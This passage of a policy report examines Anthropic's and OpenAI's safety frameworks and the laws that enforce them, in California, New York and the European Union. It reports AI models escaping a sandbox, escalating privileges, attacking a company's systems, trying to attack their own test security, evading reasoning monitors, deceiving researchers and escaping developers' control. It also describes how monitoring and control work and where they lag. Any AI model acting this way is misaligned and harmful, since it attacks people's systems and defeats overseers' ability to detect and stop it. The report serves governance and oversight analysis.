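The threshold has also been hard to define. In the current version, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also count the threshold as crossed if AI seems to have doubled the rate of progress. For example, if models' effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean it grew 81-fold (9²) in a year. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that progress must be twice as fast as it was before, so AI tools that only made up for a slowdown from other causes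 would not meet that part of the test, however much of the research they were doing.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) makes explicit that the company can still pause voluntarily. The company also says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases. That is a statement of intent, and Anthropic would not breach it by considering a pause and deciding against one.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

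Holden Karnofsky, who made the case for if-then commitments in 2024, led the rewrite. He had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, and he defends the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views.

His first argument is that the old rule put pressure on Anthropic to find that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, because any other finding could stop its work. This seems plausible. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it, which gave the company a reason to read doubtful evidence favourably. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for replacing a junior researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming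 increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

When Anthropic couldn't tell from tests whether its models would help people make biological weapons, it added the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. But it could add them at reasonable cost, so the case doesn't show what it would have done if caution had meant stopping. The replacement policy also leaves some pressure against finding that a model is highly capable, since such a finding can still lead to delays and outside review.

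Karnofsky also argues that a pause by one company wouldn't help much. Anthropic makes a similar argument in the policy, saying that the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

How far this is true depends on the kind of risk. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so a pause by a careful company changes little. The risk that a company loses control of its own model is different, because each company adds to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in this way. The total risk is

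1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

If one of them pauses and the others carry on as before, it falls to

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%.

That is a fifth lower, which is a worthwhile reduction. The pause could still do more harm than good if the company's safety research was protecting everyone else, or if careless competitors gained from its absence. So the argument depends largely on how much good Anthropic does by remaining a leading AI company. That is hard for outsiders to check, and Anthropic has an interest in believing it does a lot of good.

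Third, Karnofsky argues that the old policy had worked in important respects. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he describes one aim of such policies as creating "forcing functions".

Forcing functions are requirements that make a company treat safety work as urgent. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gives the ASL-3 standard as an example. To meet the standard, the company built increasingly accurate classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy.

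This success is also an argument against the change. The safeguards were urgent because Anthropic couldn't launch certain models without them, but it can miss one of its new goals without delaying anything. A duty also seems to have changed lawyers' conduct more than a goal did.

### Whether people were entitled to rely on the promise

Critics reply that Anthropic's staff had presented the policy as binding, and that people relied on it. Someone who took a job at Anthropic or argued against stricter laws partly because of the promise to pause would have reason to feel misled. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the change broke promises many people had relied on, and writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version contains "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases".

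Karnofsky accepts part of this. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. But he says it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. His defence is more convincing for people who read the policy after October 2024 than for those who read the original, in which Anthropic rejected competitors' behaviour as an excuse.

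In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, compares three options Anthropic had: keep the promise and pause when required, keep it and then use the escape clause, or drop it openly. GovAI first reacted negatively to the rewrite, but came to think that honesty about constraints is better than keeping "commitments that won't be followed in practice". It also found that Anthropic hadn't lowered its existing safeguards. It remains ambivalent because other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and because the new reports largely rely on what Anthropic says about itself.

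GovAI's preference for openness makes sense if Anthropic was never going to pause, but in that case the original promise was misleading. If Anthropic might have paused, dropping the promise removed a real constraint. Even if Anthropic had kept the promise and later used the escape clause, it would have had to name a reckless competitor and lobby for regulation before going ahead.

### How Anthropic has met its new goals

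Version 3 requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment (making models behave as intended) and policy. The company calls them "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets and grades its own progress. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording, so readers can check whether a goal has changed.

| Goal set in February 2026 | Due | Anthropic's account |
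|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Started two |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, then decided against a follow-up goal |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared the goal met on 8 July |
| Check systematically that Claude's training and behaviour fit its published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Did part of it, then retired the goal on 19 October |
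| Build an internal method for finding holes in its biological and chemical weapons filters that matches its bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October |

The last of these has the clearest evidence. Anthropic compared its automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took a day or two instead of weeks or months.

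The results on the constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, are less impressive. Anthropic kept the document up to date and used it in its assessments. It also checked a sample of its training data and, reasonably, stopped routine checks after finding nothing that existing reviews had missed. But it tested its arguments about alignment less thoroughly than it had intended, and gave no reason.

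Anthropic also delayed one of its security projects, moving the deadline for studying isolated computer networks from May to September to put more effort into other security work. It then said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components", though it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original plan. According to Anthropic (2026), several larger goals remain open, including a July 2027 goal to strengthen security across the company.

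This is a fairly good record for voluntary goals, and it is better documented than most of the professional cases. However, Anthropic chose goals and dates it thought it could meet, and it graded its own results.

### What the Risk Reports have revealed

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it must estimate the remaining risk from its models, discuss whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry, and explain why the benefits justify the risks. If the company defends a decision mainly by pointing to the risks that other developers' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and one other officer decide.

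Anthropic published the first report in February 2026 and the second on 14 August, just within the limit. The 186-page second report reveals a model more capable than any that Anthropic had released, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", which it later attributed to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

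*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, says that the company found a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic activated these protections in May 2025, so the gap must have been open when it published the first Risk Report. An outsider comparing that report with the policy would have concluded that Anthropic had kept its promise.

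The disclosure also counts in favour of the new system. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the Risk Reports, but he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he had been wrong, because Anthropic was revealing alarming things it didn't have to disclose. He added that this held only if Anthropic wasn't leaving out the worst.

Outside reviewers could test that condition, but Anthropic has to arrange a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and its redactions would stop an outside researcher from judging the conclusions. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to ask for a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete report and can publish their criticisms, but they can't block a release.

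Anthropic has tried the process before being required to. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of the first report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size and question framing. METR didn't say the risk was high, but its criticism suggests that the temptation Karnofsky described, to reach a reassuring conclusion on weak evidence, remains after the rewrite.

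Anthropic may also have missed one of its new deadlines. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* alleges that version 3.0 required the company to publish an analysis of its Claude Mythos Preview model when outside partners first got access, which seems to have been well before 7 April 2026. Anthropic revised this rule in May. It must now publish an analysis when it releases a model publicly, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, so early access for a few partners might not require one.

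### An ideal, a correction or a broken promise

The old policy's ASL-3 protections are still a duty in substance, and Anthropic treated the gap in them as a failure it had to report. The stronger safeguards have become an ideal, but they could still influence the company because Anthropic has to state in every Risk Report how far it falls short of them.

The withdrawal of the promise to pause is the hardest part to classify. The case for calling it an honest correction is that Anthropic announced the change, gave reasons and admitted what hadn't worked. As far as outsiders can tell, it also acted before any pause was due. Anthropic said that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones continue, had not yet arisen.

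But the main reason Anthropic gave doesn't quite support the change. It argued that one company might find the strongest safeguards impossible to build alone, citing a RAND report that called the highest level of security "currently not possible". That is a good reason not to promise the safeguards, but it doesn't justify dropping a promise to pause without them, because a company can stop training a model whether or not the safeguards exist. It had become difficult for Anthropic to keep that promise and stay at the front of the field.

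Anthropic's promise to pause seems best described as broken, even though the company followed its own procedure for changing the policy and was open about the change. It had told a government that the promise was the policy's most notable feature, and it withdrew the promise as its models approached the thresholds that would have made it hard to keep.

The kinder descriptions would be more convincing if Anthropic held back a profitable model for safety reasons when its policy didn't require it to. That would suggest that the old standard still had some force. It's unclear whether the unreleased model in the August report is an example. It scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons for keeping it private, including that it might be too dangerous to release or might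 simply be specialised for Anthropic's own work.

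## OpenAI's safety framework in two tests

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a rule much like the one Anthropic dropped. If a model reaches the highest level of danger, OpenAI must halt the model's development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The framework faced two tests in 2026. In February, critics said that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the framework required. In August, OpenAI slowed work on a much more capable model, Astra, and cited the framework as a reason.

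### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI published the first version of the framework in December 2023. The second, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical level. Both 2026 tests concerned cyberattacks.

| | High | Critical |
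|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
| What OpenAI must do during development | Meet its High standard of security | Halt until it has specified safeguards and security that would meet a Critical standard |
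| What OpenAI must do before release | Reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently | The same |

"Severe harm" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do about each model. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and makes the final decision. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. So the person who decides whether to delay a release usually also runs the business that would lose money from the delay.

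A clause in the framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has produced a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's of October 2024, which also covered a rival that was only about to cross a threshold. But it's easy to have stronger safeguards than a rival that has almost none, so the limit on overall risk is the most important condition, and OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause in either test.

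The second version also narrowed the framework in places. OpenAI stopped tracking the risk that models could persuade people on a large scale, and now handles it through other policies. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics and gave safety drills a lower priority.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026 and treated it as its first model with High cyber capability. The safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires for such models include protection against misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend) "for large-scale internal deployment". This protection could include monitoring the model's actions or limiting its internet access.

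The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place, and that it had therefore also broken California's new AI law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's response. OpenAI said it needed the safeguards only if High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

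The framework uses the words "in conjunction with" in the column that explains why High cyber capability is dangerous, where a sentence warns that a model with long-range autonomy might get around OpenAI's controls. The next column lists the required safeguards and does not make them conditional on long-range autonomy. OpenAI therefore treated part of the reason for the safeguards as a condition for requiring them.

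A separate table in the framework gives OpenAI more support. It requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. That seems to cover every such model, but the table lists the requirement as the response to long-range autonomy, so it could apply only to models with that capability.

An appendix supports the opposite reading. It lists several ways to show that a model is safe from misalignment, and one is to show through testing that the model can't act autonomously. There would be little reason to list this as a way to meet the standard if a lack of autonomy exempted a model from it. Under that reading, OpenAI had to prove that its model lacked autonomy, which would have been difficult. The company said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model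 had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler agreed. The text mostly supports their reading, though all three had criticised OpenAI before and no neutral body has ruled on the question.

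Even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI wrote it and could have made it clearer. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, partly for this reason. OpenAI also had about eight weeks to clarify the rule. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that by 10 December 2025 the company was already planning as though its new models could be High. But OpenAI explained its reading only in the safety report that came out with the model.

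The critics' case is also incomplete. The requirement applies to large-scale use inside OpenAI, not to public release, so whether the company broke it depends on how widely its own staff used the model. They probably used a new coding model a great deal, but neither side has shown this in its published argument.

### From a warning to a release in 27 days

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, AI models OpenAI was testing carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and said that government agencies would test the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026),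 this may have been the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

More details came on 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also built a new monitoring system, which works in stages:

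1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small chunk of text that a model produces at each step.
2. If a detector finds something suspicious, more powerful automated investigators examine the model's reasoning and actions.
3. The system aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of flagging a problem. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages staff.
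4. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

On that timetable, a model could carry on for about an hour after the system first flagged it, which is a long time for software that can break into computers.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring would take roughly 20% as much computing power as running the model being monitored. The estimate doesn't cover all of OpenAI's computing power, although Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described it as "a fifth of the machine". A job that needs 100 chips to run the model would need about 20 more for monitoring, which is a substantial addition for something that customers don't buy.

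On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. In tests led by experts, Astra had escaped from a well-defended web browser and run commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

At first, only a small group of testers could use GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions. Other users could get help with defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws, but not with creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

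The evidence that the safeguards were good enough is mixed. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving prohibited cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a test with no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. It also reports that Astra controlled its written reasoning better than the older model, Sol, did, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to. The monitors depend partly on reading that reasoning, so one of the main new safeguards was weaker against Astra than it would have been against Sol.

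### Whether OpenAI obeyed the rule to halt

Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified what would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused a good deal of work on Astra but continued training and tests that met the stricter security rules. It could fairly reply that a Critical rating was only a possibility on 7 August, and that it was specifying the new standard as it went along. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standard before resuming work.

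But this made the decision to release Astra very hard to check. The framework's appendix gives examples of safeguards for the High level only, so outsiders had no published Critical standard to compare with what OpenAI did. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August it was still promising to revise it. OpenAI hadn't committed to making the update by then, but doing so would have taken little effort and made the halt rule much more useful.

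### Whether the framework caused the slowdown

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development "as required by the company's preparedness framework". OpenAI's own posts give a more complicated account.

| What OpenAI did | Main reason in its posts |
|---|---|
| Stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident |
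| Paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks | Hugging Face incident |
| Paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules | Possible Critical rating |
| Extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools | Possible Critical rating |
| Held back its largest training run until 28 August | New safety and security requirements, which followed both |
| Limited access to Astra's advanced cyber functions | Confirmed Critical rating |

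(The August post mentions both developments when it explains the two-week pause, but the September post links the pause to the incident.)

The incident therefore seems to have led to the broad stop in training, and the framework to the special treatment of Astra. OpenAI says Astra had no part in the attack, so without the rating the company would have had less reason to single Astra out.

The February dispute is a reason to doubt that the framework alone would have been enough. The same document was in force then, and OpenAI interpreted a requirement in a way that spared it some safeguards. Six months later it accepted much more expensive ones. The obvious change in between was the attack. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

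The two rules also differ in clarity. The rule at issue in February had a phrase nearby that OpenAI could present as a condition. The rule to halt at Critical has no such phrase, so ignoring it would have been much harder to explain. It may have worked, when the February rule failed, because it was clearer.

Legal exposure probably explains less. Since May 2026, OpenAI's official framework under California law has been a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Its top cyber tier has almost the same definition as the Critical level, but the document contains no rule to halt development. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including practices beyond what the law requires. Fear of being sued over the attack may still have encouraged caution, even though California didn't sue until November.

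Government pressure is harder to assess. OpenAI knew that agencies would be testing Astra, so it had a reason to disclose the danger before they found it. OpenAI didn't say in its posts whether any agency asked for a delay.

There was also pressure from inside the industry. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) mentions resignations, warnings from former researchers and a shortage of computing power. Heavy use of Astra after the release caused the shortage, so the shortage can't explain what happened in August.

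It seems most likely that the attack made OpenAI willing to slow down, and that the framework helped it decide which model to slow and gave staff a rule to cite. OpenAI's internal records could be used to test this, since the framework requires the company to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. If staff had planned the restrictions on Astra before they saw the test results of early August, the rating only labeled a plan they already had. The framework did affect the decision if managers wanted to continue and gave way because of the halt rule.

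A future case could provide even better evidence. A model might reach the Critical threshold for biological weapons when there has been no recent incident and a competitor is about to release something similar. If OpenAI halted then, the framework would be the best explanation for its decision.

### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October.

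Giving up a release is a stronger sign of restraint than delaying one by a few weeks. But OpenAI may have sacrificed little commercially. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, and a model that ignores instructions is a bad product anyway. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited at most two months for a replacement.

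It's also unclear whether "the bar" was part of the framework. The High and Critical levels measure what a model can do, while the reported problems concern how this model tended to behave. But the framework accepts evidence that a model rarely deceives people as one kind of safeguard, so a deceptive model with Critical cyber capability could fail its requirements. OpenAI could also have applied some other internal standard.

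Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, called OpenAI's decision "great news" in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He added that outsiders need a way to find out how companies make such decisions, which shouldn't depend only on a voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies how groups of AI agents behave, also supported the decision but said OpenAI hadn't released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

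### How OpenAI is rewriting its rules

On the day it confirmed the shelving, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company now believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. That would be a large change from the 2025 framework, under which the strictest requirements during development begin only when a model reaches or approaches the Critical level. The proposed rule would cover even runs on models that nobody yet considers dangerous.

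Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. For OpenAI they are still a goal, which it calls an "aspirational north star". The documentation itself could become a duty, depending on the wording of a new framework that OpenAI was still preparing.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI also said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It trains models in environments without an internet connection and stops the work automatically if a monitor detects that a model has got online, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Once someone gives the order to stop, research systems must cut off a model's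 output within 35 seconds. An auditor could test this target, but it doesn't replace the 30-minute limits in the August post, which cover raising an alarm and deciding what to do.

OpenAI has also proposed rules for the whole industry. An AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports that developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't specify the threshold or what a company would have to do to pass the check.

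OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, and says its own pause hurt its competitive position. Anthropic made a similar argument when it withdrew its promise to pause. The 2025 framework's rule to halt at Critical doesn't depend on an industry agreement, although the escape clause might soften the rule. If the new framework makes halting conditional on what other companies do, OpenAI will have made much the same change as Anthropic.

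## When law or outside auditors stand behind a company's own rules

Since January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to seek fines from large AI companies that break their own safety frameworks. The federal government has asked companies to hire outside auditors but has made nothing compulsory. In both cases, the companies still write most of the rules.

### What California's law requires

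*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework.

The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, protects its model weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must then follow the approach it describes, but the law doesn't set the thresholds or require the company to stop work when a model crosses one.

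A large developer has several other duties:

- If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The public may therefore learn of a weaker rule only after it has taken effect.
- When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part.
- It must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
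- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, how it manages them or whether it follows its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A company with revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so even for the smallest company in this group, the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. Fines for several violations could add up to more, but the law doesn't define how to count violations.

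SB 53 may do more by protecting employees. Large developers must give staff who handle the risk of serious incidents an anonymous way to report dangers, and must send each person who reports one a monthly update on what has happened to the report. Many doctors who stayed silent about a colleague lacked this kind of feedback. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. The BART engineers would have had a stronger case under such a rule.

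Outsiders will still find it hard to count breaches. According to The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Nobody will be able to use these summaries to compile a list of offenders like the one Goldacre's team made for clinical trials.

### New York and the European Union

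New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The ban was the bill's only important safety standard that companies would not have written for themselves. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban, cut the fines and brought the act close to SB 53.

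The European Union's AI Act sets general duties for developers of the most capable models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign still write their own frameworks, but they must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and they may continue developing or selling a model only if its risks are within that level. They must also normally bring in independent evaluators. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, but the act still applies to both.

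| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | Due from January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who sets the risk thresholds | The company | The company | The company, under a more detailed code |
| Time allowed for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
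| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. A fine of that size could plausibly affect a release decision.

### Whether fines lead companies to promise less

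If a company can be fined for breaking its own rules, the easiest way to avoid a fine is to write rules that are hard to break. A company that promises to "pause training" under certain conditions can be caught training, but it would face little risk of a fine if it promised only to "consider whether to pause." SB 53 would allow either promise. Privacy policies in the US developed in a similar way. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its published policy, so lawyers often draft policies that reserve broad rights to use people's data.

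Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. The compliance framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic said it kept both documents because the voluntary policy should describe what it thinks best practice should be, even where this goes beyond the law or differs from it.

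Critics see the separation as a way to keep the attorney general from enforcing the most expensive promises. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic changed the voluntary document to withdraw its promise to pause.

Both readings could be right. If a company could be fined for missing any goal in its safety policy, its lawyers would probably remove many of the goals. A separate document lets the company keep them. Illinois lawyers can admit to doing no unpaid work for much the same reason, since the 50 hours are only a goal. But using separate documents didn't preserve Anthropic's promise to pause, the part of its policy that critics most wanted to keep.

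OpenAI's timing looks more suspicious, because it adopted its separate legal framework, which has no rule to halt development, about three months after the Midas Project accused it of breaking SB 53. OpenAI may have had other reasons, such as wanting one document to cover the laws of several places.

These cases show that companies can satisfy SB 53 without putting their strongest promises in the document they write to comply with it. Neither case shows that the law caused a company to weaken a promise. Anthropic began loosening its promise to pause in October 2024, almost a year before California passed the law.

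Separate documents may also protect companies less than they expect. California defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for handling catastrophic risk. A voluntary safety policy seems to fit that definition whatever the company calls it, so the attorney general could argue that the company has to comply with it. Because the rule against misleading statements covers everything a company says about managing catastrophic risk, a company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while secretly breaking it could still be liable. Neither argument would work against a company that openly withdrew a promise.

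### Enforcement in California

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was an early chance to test SB 53. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, doesn't appear to have taken any public action on the Midas Project's allegation. Companies therefore have no official answer on how to read an ambiguous framework, though the lack of public action doesn't mean he rejected the allegation.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on two older laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers harm to rights the public shares. The title page cites both laws but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still support the case, because the Unfair Competition Law treats violations of other laws as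 "unlawful" practices.

California's suit mainly accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major lab has identified. He said that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would work with Bonta's office on "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

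SB 53 would have been hard to use as the basis for this suit. Most of its definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage). The Hugging Face attack apparently caused none of these. The remaining definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. So OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report the attack, even though it was one of the best-known AI accidents of the year.

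The older laws also offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides for fines against developers, whereas Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. The fines he seeks look small at first. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the amount as $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents, the total would be

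80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, with violations counted on the basis of individual marketing messages. If a court counted every misleading statement about safety that reached a customer, OpenAI could owe far more than it would under SB 53.

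Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, and OpenAI later told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. The researchers who scored companies' pledges from public documents could not have found the others. Even the subpoena may not have produced a full count, since the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering mostly with public material and redacted messages.

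Private groups can't sue under SB 53, but they can try suing under the Unfair Competition Law. Four days before Bonta's suit, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at several companies, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, which may be difficult for groups that campaign on AI.

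If Bonta wins on the claim that OpenAI misled the public, moving a promise into a voluntary document will protect companies less, because the claim depends on what the company told people, not on which document it used. Companies might then promise less everywhere, but they would also have more reason to keep the promises they still made.

### The White House accord

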